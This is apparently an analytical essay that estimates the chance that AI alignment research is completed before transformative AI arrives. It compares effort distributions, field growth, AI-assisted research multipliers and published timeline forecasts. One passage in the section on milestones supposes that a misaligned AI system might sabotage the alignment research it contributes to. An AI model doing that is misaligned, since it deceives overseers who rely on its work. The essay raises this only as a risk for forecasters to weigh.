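Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, used a Pareto distribution to forecast progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). They supported this choice with an argument from units like the one above, the theory of stable distributions and a rule of Laplace's for events that have never happened. According to *New Paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, they were forecasting when people would have a clear idea of how much further progress was needed, which is slightly different from when AGI would arrive. They estimated a 13% chance that people would have this clear idea within 30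 years.

Their distribution was over time, but the same mathematics can apply to effort. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) studies the tendency for things that have lasted longer to have longer left, and notes that it can also occur in quantities that build up over time, such as an album's sales.

The argument from ignorance does not tell us α, and the choice matters a great deal. The median of D is z × 2^(1/α), which in the base example gives the following results:

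| α | Median of D (researcher-years) | P |
|---|---|---|
| 0.301 | 100,000 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 40,000 | 44% |
| 1 | 20,000 | 63% |

Ord describes an argument by the physicist Richard Gott for α = 1. The argument starts with the same probability for every order of magnitude of lifespan, then gives less weight to long lifespans, because a random moment in a long lifespan is less likely to fall at any particular age. Applied to alignment, it would give an even chance that the field is already at least halfway through the work required. Ord warns that the argument depends on having no other information, and people do know something about alignment. Dearnaley, for example, is "rather certain" that the work is not yet 40% done, while α = 1 gives a 60% chance that it is. We therefore use α = 0.301, which keeps the median at 100,000.

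If α is at most 1, the mean of D is infinite because rare, enormous values dominate it. P is still well defined because it depends only on the probability that D is below the effort reached at each date.

When cumulative effort grows at a constant log rate g, the chance that the problem is still unsolved after t years is

(C(0)/C(t))^α = e^(−αgt)

This is the formula for a constant hazard rate of αg per year. In the base example, αg is 0.301 × 0.182, or 0.055, so the field has a 5.3% chance of finishing in the next year, and the same chance in each later year if it hasn't already finished. The chance stays constant because effort grows just fast enough to offset the growing evidence that the problem is hard.

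A Pareto distribution is a problematic choice because its density is highest at the amount of work the field has already done. Cotton-Barratt points out that it always leaves a non-trivial chance of success at any minute, even when we can see that we are not that close. In the comments on a cross-post of his Global Priorities Project essay, a reader asked whether the difficulty of any set of solved problems had ever followed this distribution, and Cotton-Barratt replied that he was not really defending it.

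Large amounts of predictable work make the problem worse. Dearnaley expects researchers to face a very big block of painstaking work to reduce the chance of failure, even after they basically know what to do. Suppose finding the right approach has the Pareto distribution above, and the remaining work then takes another 30,000 researcher-years. The field cannot finish by the two-year or five-year date, and P falls from 31% to 17%. Fallenstein and Mennen's distinction matters here because ignorance may justify a Pareto distribution for when the path becomes clear without justifying one for when the work is finished.

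### Exponential: a constant chance per researcher-year

Finally, we can imagine research as a search in which every researcher-year has the same small chance λ of producing the solution, whatever came before. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches x is then

F_D(x) = 1 − e^(−λ(x − C(0)))

If we want a median of 90,000 further researcher-years, λ must be ln 2/90,000, or about one in 130,000.

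With a Pareto distribution, the chance of finishing is constant per calendar year, while with an exponential it is constant per unit of work. In a growing field, the exponential's annual chance therefore rises as more people search. Its hazard rate is λgC(t), which increases by 20% a year in the base example. If the work isn't already finished, the chance of finishing it is 1.5% in the first year, 9% in the eleventh and 45% in the twenty-first. According to Ord, the human risk of death also rises exponentially in later life.

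An exponential distribution is reasonable if we know λ, as we might for a search through a list of known length. Otherwise, failure is evidence that λ is lower than we thought, and the exponential doesn't account for this. After another 90,000 researcher-years without success, the median remaining effort would still be 90,000 researcher-years. Davidson makes the same objection to assuming a constant annual chance of developing artificial general intelligence, because that chance would be the same even after 10,000 years of failed attempts.

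Ord shows what happens when we admit that we do not know the rate. Suppose that λ could be anything from zero to some maximum K, with every value equally likely. The chance of still having no solution after a further w researcher-years is the average of e^(−λw) over those values:

(1 − e^(−Kw))/(Kw)

Once Kw is large, the exponential term almost vanishes and the average is close to 1/(Kw), a power law with α = 1. The curve for each λ falls exponentially, but the average falls much more slowly because a long run of failure is evidence that λ is small. This result holds only if λ could be very close to zero. If we are sure that λ exceeds some minimum, the tail eventually becomes exponential again.

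### How much the shape matters

The table gives the chance of finishing by each arrival date, after conditioning, and the resulting P. The base example uses the wide lognormal.

| Shape of D | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow lognormal (log standard deviation 0.5) | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 17% | over 99% | 19% |
| Wide lognormal (1.797) | 4.5% | 13% | 33% | 75% | 25% |
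| Exponential, median 90,000 remaining | 3.3% | 11% | 33% | 94% | 27% |
| Log-uniform, 10,000 to 1,000,000 | 7.9% | 20% | 40% | 79% | 30% |
| Pareto, median 100,000 | 10% | 24% | 42% | 67% | 31% |

After conditioning, the wide lognormal has a median of about 125,000, while the other four distributions have medians of 100,000. Lowering the lognormal's original median to about 74,000 brings its conditioned median to 100,000 and raises its P to 28%, just above the exponential's.

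With the medians matched, the five answers rank by how much probability each distribution puts just above today's effort. The narrow lognormal puts almost none there, so the field has practically no chance of finishing in time if AI arrives within five years. The probability of finishing within two years is 3.3% under the exponential, 5.6% under the adjusted lognormal, 7.9% under the log-uniform and 10% under the Pareto. The base example gives a 60% chance that AI arrives within five years, so this small region of D has a large effect on the answer.

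If two distributions have the same median, the one with more probability just above today's effort must have less somewhere else. The Pareto distribution gives a lower chance of success at the late date, 67% compared with more than 99% for the narrow lognormal. This lowers P by about five percentage points, but the Pareto's higher chances at the two early dates raise P by about ten points, and its higher chance at the ten-year date adds another six.

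The totals therefore hide much larger differences at particular dates. If transformative AI were certain to arrive in five years, the probability of enough research being done in time would be 0.3% under the narrow lognormal and 24% under the Pareto, even though both have the same median for D. If it were certain to arrive in 20 years, the narrow lognormal would give the higher probability. MIRI quotes a related conclusion from Fallenstein and Mennen, that a Pareto distribution calls for "much greater emphasis on short-term strategies" than a less skewed one with the same median.

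To choose between the shapes, it may help to ask how likely the field would be to finish if it doubled its total effort from 10,000 to 20,000 researcher-years. The narrow lognormal gives less than 0.1%, the exponential 7%, the base example 9%, the log-uniform 15% and the Pareto 19%. People may find these probabilities easier to judge than α or σ. Someone who finds 19% absurd should not use the Pareto distribution, even if the argument from ignorance seems natural.

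One reason to favour the lower answers is that alignment may require several separate advances, and the field finishes only when it has all of them. When Davidson modelled artificial general intelligence this way, the chance of success started very low, rose considerably and then slowly declined. But when he kept the total chance over the first century fixed, this model soon gave forecasts similar to those of a model without separate parts. By then he was assuming only that at least one part was unfinished. If we know that several parts of alignment are unfinished, we should put less probability just above 10,000.

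### What failure so far tells us

Conditioning on the field's failure so far changes an optimist's estimate much more than a pessimist's. A lognormal with a median of 30,000 and the base example's width gives a 27% chance that the field would have solved alignment by now. Removing that 27% raises the median to about 56,000 and lowers P from 54% to 37%. With a median of 1,000,000, the chance of success by now was only 0.5%, so P falls by about half a percentage point.

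Davidson examines the same question in more detail in his work on artificial general intelligence. He divides research into trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. He starts with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the next trial's chance of success as 1/(n + 2) after n failures and no successes. If each calendar year since the field of AI began in 1956 counts as a trial, the rule implies that the founders should have expected a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years.

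Davidson keeps the method but replaces this optimistic starting point. He chooses the chance that the first trial succeeds, 1/N, and a number v, which he calls "virtual successes", that sets how firmly we hold our initial view. After n failures, the chance for the next trial is

1/(N + n/v)

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example in which the first trial has a one in 100 chance of success. After 100 failures, the chance falls to one in 200 with one virtual success, but only to one in 110 with ten. Davidson prefers to use between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes. He treats each calendar year as a trial and sets the first-trial probability at around one in 300, so the 64 failures up to 2020 lowered it only to about one in 364. He concludes that failure so far cannot by itself justify a very low chance of success soon. Such a low estimate has to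 come mainly from an initial belief that the problem was very hard.

To apply the same rule to alignment, suppose that each researcher-year is a trial, v is 1, and the median of D before any work began was 100,000, so the first trial had about a one in 100,000 chance of success. After 10,000 researcher-years without success, the chance per researcher-year is about one in 110,000, and P is 24%, almost the same as in the base example.

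However, Davidson preferred to define a research trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far. A field that grows exponentially then completes the same number of trials each year, about 18 in the base example. This definition needs a starting point above zero, because a 1% increase from zero is still zero. If we start at 100 researcher-years and keep the original median of 100,000, the field has already completed 463 trials without success, and P is only 10%. Given these failures, the median is about a billion researcher-years.

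The answers differ so much because the rule has a heavy tail in the number of trials. Each trial raises the total effort by 1%, so a long run of further failures implies an enormous D. Davidson's definition may suit artificial general intelligence, but anyone who uses it for alignment should check the median it implies.

People who are unsure which distribution is right can average several of them, but they need to update the weights on the fact that alignment is still unsolved. Suppose we initially give equal weight to the lognormals with medians of 30,000 and 1,000,000, perhaps because we think alignment is either ordinary engineering or something much harder. The first gave a 73% chance that alignment would still be unsolved today, and the second gave more than 99%. Updating therefore shifts the weights to 42% and 58%, and P is 19%. Averaging the two final values of P, 37% and 6%, with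 equal weights would give 22%, which is too high because it ignores that the optimistic distribution gave a lower probability to what happened.

### If no amount of effort is enough

With all these distributions, we assume that some amount of work would solve alignment. To allow for a probability q that no amount would, we multiply P by 1 − q, because the field never finishes in those cases. If q is 20%, the base example's 25% falls to 20%.

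Here q is the probability we assign today, knowing that the problem has not yet been solved. That failure makes impossibility more likely, because an impossible problem was certain to remain unsolved. In Davidson's model, an initial 20% chance that artificial general intelligence is impossible rises to 23% by 2020 if the first-trial probability is one in 300, and to 67% if it is one in ten. The base example gave a 90% chance that a solvable alignment problem would still be unsolved, so an initial 20% chance of impossibility becomes 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9), or 22%, and P becomes 19%.

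We also need to avoid counting impossibility twice. After conditioning, the base example puts about 25% of its probability on values of D above 383,376, which the field does not reach even by the 20-year date. Those values contribute nothing to P, just as if alignment were impossible. Someone who chose a wide upper tail because alignment might have no solution has already included q and should not also multiply by 1 − q.

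## Entering the path of research effort

Published sources usually give only a headcount for one year and a growth rate, so we have to build C(t), the path of cumulative effort, from those.

### From headcount to cumulative effort

Let r(t) be the full-time-equivalent headcount t years from now, which is also the field's annual effort in researcher-years. Cumulative effort is the stock of past work plus everything the field adds from today:

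C(t) = C(0) + ∫₀ᵗ r(s) ds

The stock is the sum of all past headcounts. A field that employed 100 people in its first year, 200 in its second and 400 in its third has a stock of 700 researcher-years.

If r₀ is today's headcount, the three simplest paths give:

- **Constant effort:** C(t) = C(0) + r₀t
- **Linear growth, adding a researchers each year:** C(t) = C(0) + r₀t + at²/2
- **Exponential growth at log rate g:** C(t) = C(0) + (r₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

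The base example uses the shorter formula 10,000 × 1.2^t. The exponential path reduces to this only when r₀/g equals C(0), which fixes today's headcount at 10,000 × ln 1.2, or 1,823. (The field adds 2,000 researcher-years in the first year because the headcount rises during it.)

The base example assumes that the stock and the headcount grow at the same rate, which is true only after a long period of steady growth. If a field has grown at log rate g for τ years, its stock is (r₀/g)(1 − e^(−gτ)). At 20% a year, the last factor is 0.99 after 25 years, so the shorter formula is almost exact. After only five years, the factor is 0.60 and the stock is still growing much faster than the headcount.

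When hiring speeds up, cumulative effort lags behind headcount. Suppose headcount growth in the base example jumped from 20% to 50% today. Cumulative effort would grow by 22% in the first year, 40% in the fifth and 48% in the tenth. After five years, headcount would be 7.6 times as large, but cumulative effort only four times as large. The formula C(t) = 10,000 × 1.5^t leaves out this lag and implies that the field already has 4,055 researchers. It gives a completion probability of 50% instead of the correct 40%.

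### Counting the same people in D and C

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the most detailed headcount. It lists 67 active organisations with about 600 full-time-equivalent researchers in technical AI safety, and fits a growth rate of 21% a year. It counts another 500 people in governance, policy and advocacy, who belong in C(t) only if D includes their work.

McAleese intuitively guessed the number of researchers at each organisation after looking at its staff page, LinkedIn and its research output. He included only teams working full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He estimated 40 researchers at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind, and accepted that he could be missing many people who work on safety some of the time.

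One commenter noticed that the 2025 version also raised the figures for earlier years. If McAleese keeps finding people who were already in the field, he is probably missing some of today's researchers too, and the commenter suggested an undercount of 50–100%. McAleese replied that he had added more organisations and changed his method. He now assigns each organisation its current size for every year since its founding, which overstates the early field's size and understates its growth. His separate estimates of 300 researchers in 2022 and 600 in 2025 imply growth of 26% a year, but that rate is too high if the 2022 list was less complete than the 2025 one.

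Dearnaley's range of 3,600 to 27,000 researcher-years uses his broader definition, which includes part-time work. McAleese's headcount implies a stock of roughly 2,900 researcher-years if we add up his table and assume each organisation has been its current size since its founding, or about 3,200 if we use the steady-growth formula, 604/ln 1.21. Dearnaley's central figure of 10,000 is about three times as large as either estimate.

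Either definition works if we use it for both D and C(t). Someone who thinks the job is 10% done would put the median of D at 100,000 on the broad definition and 32,000 on the narrow one. The table assumes 20% growth and shows the results when the definitions don't match.

| Median of D | Effort so far | P |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (broad) | 10,000 (broad) | 25% |
| 32,000 (narrow) | 3,200 (narrow) | 25% |
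| 100,000 (broad) | 3,200 (narrow) | 14% |
| 32,000 (narrow) | 10,000 (broad) | 37% |

It is also easy to mix definitions within C(t) itself, by adding the work of McAleese's 604 researchers to Dearnaley's stock and assuming that the headcount grows at 20% a year. That gives 13%. The definitions don't match, because the ratio of headcount to stock is 604/10,000, or 6%, whereas it should be about 18% in a field that has grown steadily at 20% a year.

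Undercounting research effort by the same proportion every year does no harm if D comes from a judgement such as "10% done", because D is then too low by the same proportion as C(t). The undercount matters if D comes from a comparison with another project, such as steam-engine safety, because only C(t) is too low.

### How much growth changes the answer

All four paths below start with 10,000 researcher-years done and 1,823 researchers at work. The linear path adds 365 researchers a year, which is 20% of the starting headcount.

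| Path of the headcount | Researchers after 20 years | Finished by 2 years | By 5 years | By 10 years | By 20 years | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1,823 | 3.8% | 8.7% | 16% | 26% | 12% |
| Linear | 9,100 | 4.5% | 12% | 26% | 49% | 19% |
| 20% a year | 70,000 | 4.5% | 13% | 33% | 75% | 25% |
| 50% a year | 6.1 million | 5.6% | 23% | 67% | over 99% | 40% |

The field's growth rate makes little difference if transformative AI arrives in two years. By then, growing 50% a year would have produced only 8% more total work than growing 20% a year. If it arrives in ten years, the faster growth raises the chance of finishing the research from 33% to 67%.

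The second column shows whether a path is believable. In a reply to a commenter, McAleese listed the sizes of well-known projects, which he had looked up with ChatGPT. The Human Genome Project had about 3,000 researchers. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has about 3,000 people on site and 15,000 collaborators around the world. Apollo employed about 400,000 people. If the alignment field grew 20% a year for 20 years, it would be several times larger than CERN and its collaborators. At 50% a year, it would be 15 times larger than Apollo.

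If those numbers seem impossible, we can cap the headcount at a maximum K. The field grows exponentially until it reaches K and then adds K researcher-years every year. With a cap of 20,000, the 50% path stops growing after 5.9 years and P falls from 40% to 32%. The 20% path doesn't reach the cap for 13 years, so P falls only from 25% to 23%. Fast growth with a cap still gives a higher P than slower growth without one, because the extra researchers arrive early enough to help by the ten-year date.

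Real fields probably slow down gradually as they run short of candidates, mentors or money. A logistic curve, which starts out almost exponential and levels off at K, gives

C(t) = C(0) + (K/g) ln(1 + (r₀/K)(e^(gt) − 1))

With the same cap and 50% initial growth, P is 29%, which is lower than with the sudden cap because growth starts to slow straight away.

### When more researchers do not mean proportionally more progress

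So far we have assumed that ten people working for one year achieve as much as one person working for ten years. In practice, people duplicate each other's work, spend time coordinating and compete for the same equipment. A simple correction is to raise the headcount to a power λ below one. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress.

If we count today's researchers at full value, annual effort becomes r₀ × (r(t)/r₀)^λ. When headcount grows at log rate g, effective effort grows at log rate λg. Setting λ = 0.5 lowers P in the base example from 25% to 17%.

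However, this applies the penalty only to future growth. If crowding also reduced productivity in the past, each researcher in the much smaller field of 2010 achieved more than a researcher does today. The work done so far then equals 20,000 researcher-years at today's productivity, so someone who believes the job is 10% done should set the median of D at 200,000. The effective stock grows by only 9.5% a year, and P falls to 11%.

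Nobody has measured λ for alignment, but economists and forecasters use similar exponents for AI research in general. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Compute here means the computing power available for experiments. Ten times as many researchers sharing the same computers would make about 3.5 times as much progress. If computing power also grew tenfold, progress would too. This model supports a λ of about 0.5 for alignment only if alignment research depends heavily on experiments and computing power does not keep up with the number of researchers.

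Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes the stronger claim that alignment researchers do not "stack". He doubts that quadrupling a team of highly skilled researchers would finish the job in anything like a quarter of the time. In his experience, each new person capable of leading research starts a new direction instead of speeding up someone else's. He thinks that assistants and other support might make one of these leaders about twice as fast, but that adding more leaders does little to speed up the existing ones.

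He illustrates this with what he calls a crappy toy model, in which every leader's approach would eventually succeed, but only after 30 years of study. The field then finishes 30 years after the first leader started, however many others join, so headcount would not affect P in our calculation. If the first leader started 22 years ago, the field would finish in eight years, in time for the 10- and 20-year arrival dates, and P would be 40%. If the first leader started five years ago, P would be zero.

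Soares acknowledges that real approaches take different lengths of time, so more leaders should help at least a little. For example, if each approach takes between 10 and 50 years, with every length equally likely, and k leaders start together, the expected time until the first one succeeds is 10 + 40/(k + 1) years. One leader takes 30 years on average, four leaders take 18, and 39 leaders take 11. The first few extra leaders save a lot of time, but no number of them can bring the expected time below 10 years.

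The main reply to Soares is that much of alignment may not depend on leaders with new visions. Dearnaley expects it to resemble nuclear or aviation safety, where people add layers of precautions, look for failures and fix them. Many people can do that work at once. McAleese similarly uses his list of projects to argue that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on major technical problems. But the people on those projects mostly knew what they were trying to build, so the projects are better evidence about the later stages of alignment than about the search for an approach.

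We can allow for both views by giving the work a minimum duration as well as a required amount of effort. The field then finishes only when it has reached D and the minimum time has passed. If some chain of discoveries needs at least eight more years, the two- and five-year dates contribute nothing to P, which falls from 25% to 19% in the base example. Someone who thinks Soares is probably right could put most of their probability on a long minimum and the rest on no minimum.

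### Adding AI labour

When AI does some of the research, or helps people do it faster, we can multiply annual effort by m(t), the number of unassisted researchers whose output one assisted researcher matches:

C(t) = C(0) + ∫₀ᵗ m(s) r(s) ds

The multiplier does not apply to C(0), because that work is already in the stock. The table shows what happens in the base example if m jumps to a fixed value today and nothing else changes.

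| Multiplier on future effort | P |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 1.4 | 29% |
| 2 | 34% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 10 | 60% |

Recent evidence supports multipliers across this whole range, partly because the studies measure different things. The highest figures come from research on AI capabilities. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone. Anthropic redacted most of the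 evidence that METR found most informative.

These numbers describe the pace of progress, which can differ greatly from m, which describes researchers' output, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through better software and more computing power for training. If better software accounts for the doubling, software progress must have become about two to three times as fast. Software progress depends on researchers and on computing power for experiments. If those matter equally, researchers' output must have risen by the square of two to three, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten, because a faster-moving field uses up easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

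Tadepalli disputes the share of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments, which would also speed up progress. Allowing for this, he puts AI's share below 50%, which would imply a smaller multiplier on labour.

Studies of individual workers give lower numbers. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording of the question. METR expected this gap because AI encourages people to do easy tasks they would otherwise skip. For example, a researcher might build a dashboard that would once have taken days but isn't important to the project. The increase in value is the better choice for m, since D measures useful work.

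Even the value figures may be too high. In an earlier METR experiment, people overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest answers of any group in the survey. A newer experiment does not resolve the question, because METR (2026) reported in February that the data were unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speedup too low.

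Output measures have a similar problem. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and used language models to estimate how long each contribution would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors produced work estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) considered Anthropic's report that contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code was as good as before, he calculated that researchers' total output had more than doubled. He did not infer an eightfold increase, because coding is only part of their job. He notes that others at METR disagree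 with him.

None of these studies measures alignment research separately, so we need to adjust their figures. One adjustment accounts for the planning and checking that Dearnaley would leave to people. If a quarter of the work stays at human speed and AI makes the rest ten times faster, a 100-hour project takes 32.5 hours, so m is 3.1. Even if AI did its share instantly, m could not exceed four.

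Access to the best models also varies. If a tenth of the field works at companies where m is 10, and m is 1.5 for everyone else, the average is about 2.4. And if a shortage of computing power limits experiments, Cotra's multiplier of ten on labour produces only about three times as much progress. We should then use either three in the table or ten with an exponent of 0.5.

For the field as a whole today, a multiplier between 1.4 and 2 is therefore easier to defend than one of ten, and it raises P to between 29% and 34%. Over a longer period, the growth of m matters more than its current value. METR's respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. The forecast rise from 2 to 2.5 is 25% in one year. If m keeps growing at that rate and the number of researchers grows by 20% a year, total effort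 grows by 50% a year, since 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5. After 20 years on the 50% path in the earlier table, 70,000 researchers could therefore produce the same effort as six million without AI's help, if each achieved as much as 87 do today.

AI labour can also change the argument about researchers whose efforts do not add up. Cotra describes a tenfold speedup as researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which hiring any number of people might not achieve. Such a speedup shortens Soares's 30-year path, while running many AI researchers in parallel does not. In the formula, extra AI researchers add to the headcount, which is raised to the power λ, and a speedup multiplies the result. Experiments that take a fixed time would still limit how far a speedup could shorten the path.

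A multiplier as high as ten would probably also make transformative AI arrive sooner, so the 60% in the table, which assumes T is unchanged, is too optimistic.

### Counting AI's help only once

We can treat AI's help as extra effort or as a reduction in the human effort required, but not both. If AI doubles researchers' output, doubling future effort gives a P of 34%. We get the same answer if we instead halve the remaining requirement, D − 10,000.

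It is easy to count AI's help twice by accident. Dearnaley estimates that alignment is 10% done, or perhaps 20% if we count only the more conceptual part and leave out detailed work that AI might be able to help with in a few years. The 20% figure gives D a median of about 50,000. If we also double future effort because AI is helping, P rises to 43%, which is nine percentage points too high. Someone who uses the lower D should apply a multiplier only for AI's help with the remaining conceptual work.

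To decide whether good news should lower D or count toward C(t), we can ask whether it would help researchers who had no AI assistants. If developers switched to a kind of model that was easier to align, those researchers would have less to do, so D should fall. AI that can run experiments overnight would not help them, so it belongs in C(t).

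## Entering the arrival date of transformative AI

The last input is T, the time until transformative AI arrives. T is the deadline for the research, so it should be the time until unsolved alignment becomes dangerous. Published forecasts are for other events, so the first step in using one is to work out whether its event comes before or after that point.

### Choosing the milestone

The right deadline for alignment research may be a milestone that comes before AI can take over the world. One candidate is the superhuman AI researcher that Lifland and colleagues forecast in November. They argue that companies are not on track to align it, and that using a misaligned one for recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI) would put people "in an extremely bad position". If they are right, the deadline is the date when companies hand over their research to AI, even if the first dangerous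 system comes later.

Other milestones may come too late to serve as the deadline for alignment research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey about AGI that is commercially available and costs at most five times as much as equivalent human labour. A system could be dangerous inside the company that built it before it met either condition.

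The milestone also affects the other two inputs. If the deadline is the first superhuman AI researcher, the field only needs to know how to align that system, which could then help align its successors. This should take less work than D in the base example, which covers early superintelligence. Combining the early deadline with that larger D makes P too low.

If the deadline is superintelligence, D can stay the same, but C(t) should include any research that trustworthy AI systems do before then. In the base example, the field has a 4.5% chance of finishing within two years. If AI systems added 100,000 researcher-years of work in that time, the chance would be 48%. That work counts only if people can rely on it, and a misaligned AI might sabotage it.

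### Time to put a solution into practice

An alignment method doesn't help until developers have applied it. If applying it takes L years, researchers have to finish their work L years before transformative AI arrives, so we replace C(t) with C(t − L).

*Implication of AI timelines on planning and solutions* works backwards from an illustrative forecast with a 10% chance of transformative AI within 15 years and a 50% chance within 30. It takes the 15-year date as the deadline, then subtracts five years for turning a "whiteboard solution" into a working one and another five for project overruns. This leaves a target date five years away, although the forecast's median is 30 years away.

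That is a sensible way to set a target, but a calculation of P should include only the first five-year deduction. The distribution of T already accounts for the early dates, and the distribution of D for the chance that the work is larger than expected.

| Time needed to put the solution into practice | P |
|---|---|
| None (base example) | 25% |
| 1 year | 21% |
| 2 years | 18% |
| 5 years | 12% |

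With a lead time L of two years, the field can no longer meet the two-year date. L should include only time that extra researchers cannot shorten, such as the months needed to train a new model with the method or to persuade every developer to adopt it. Any research needed to make the method practical belongs in D.

### What current forecasts measure

The earliest arrival date in any of the prominent forecasts is 2027, when the AI Futures Project, writing in November 2026, expected a superhuman AI researcher. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Its full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up progress, gave a median of February 2027, while extrapolating from what employees said about AI's effect on their own work gave mid-2028. The difference barely affects P, because in the base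 example the chance of finishing the research is less than 1% by the first date and less than 4% by the second.

These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so they are not complete distributions for T. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that transformative AI arrives one year from now and a 20% chance that a slowdown delays it until six years from now. P is then 5%, compared with 2% if the one-year date were certain.

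METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a note that Thomas Kwa wrote in February 2026, uses a different milestone. Kwa's model has eight parameters, while the AI Futures Project's had 33. He objected that one of the 33, which controls whether AI's ability to do long tasks grows faster than exponentially, could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. If we used those years as deadlines, that parameter would move P from 4.5% to 84%.

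Kwa left this parameter out and made several deliberately conservative assumptions, including that AI never automates quite all of the research. Even so, his median date for more than 99% automation was 2032. He suspected that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or someone deliberately slowed it. In August, Lifland and colleagues reduced their dependence on this parameter by adding two other methods, one of which extrapolates the speedup that AI gives programmers. Kokotajlo's central estimates were that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19 times a programmer's unaided speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

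The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects a much later date. In April and May 2026, the institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

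People often quote 2050 without the condition. If we combine the 80% with the median answers about dates, the chance of AGI is only 40% by 2050 and reaches 50% in about 2057. The panel may also not agree that AGI exists until some time after it is built.

| Forecast | Milestone | Central date | Years from now | Chance of finishing by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher, with no deliberate slowdown | 2027 | 1 | 2% |
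| METR | AI automates more than 99% of AI research and development | 2032 | 6 | 17% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Most panellists agree that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2047 | 21 | 78% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 | 24 | 86% |

The last column uses the D and C(t) of the base example and treats each central date as certain. Its values run from 2% to 86%, a wider range than we got by moving the median of D from 21,000 to 3.5 million researcher-years.

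The late dates also depend heavily on C(t). The chance reaches 86% only if the field keeps growing by 20% a year for 24 years, to about 145,000 researchers. If it stopped growing at 20,000, the chance would be 72%. That cap doesn't change the chances for the one-year and six-year dates.

### Reading the published number

Some well-known forecast dates are the forecasters' most likely year rather than their median. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027. They later added a note saying that this was their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year usually comes before the median when a distribution has a long tail of later dates. Entering 2027 as the median would therefore shift the whole distribution too early.

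The wording of a question can matter even more. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. Some respondents forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others forecast the same for every occupation. The two events are nearly the same, but the originally reported medians were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

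The answers also depended on whether respondents were asked for a year or a probability. Respondents asked for the year with a 50% chance of machines doing every task gave a median answer of 20 years away. Others, asked for the chance of this within 20 years, gave a median of only 30%. A single survey question is therefore a poor basis for T, and Adamczewski recommends combining the different versions.

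### From three percentiles to a distribution

Forecasters often publish three dates, such as those by which they think transformative AI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The formula needs a probability for every date, so we have to fill in the rest.

A common method is to fit a standard curve. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) took three points from each respondent, fitted a gamma distribution (a skewed curve with two adjustable parameters) to them, and averaged the results. Adamczewski points out that a curve with two parameters can pass through any two points but usually not three. One respondent in the 2023 survey gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which reduced the chance of a later date from 10% to 0.02%.

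These errors made little difference to the survey's overall result, because most of the fits were acceptable. They can matter far more when we use a single person's forecast. In August 2026, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. The table uses his forecast as the deadline and shows three ways to fill in the rest of the distribution.

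| How we fill in Lifland's forecast | P |
|---|---|
| Lognormal through the 10% and 50% points | 17% |
| All three points, with the years from 2030 to 2070 spread evenly on a logarithmic scale | 32% |
| All three points, with those years spread evenly by calendar year | 42% |

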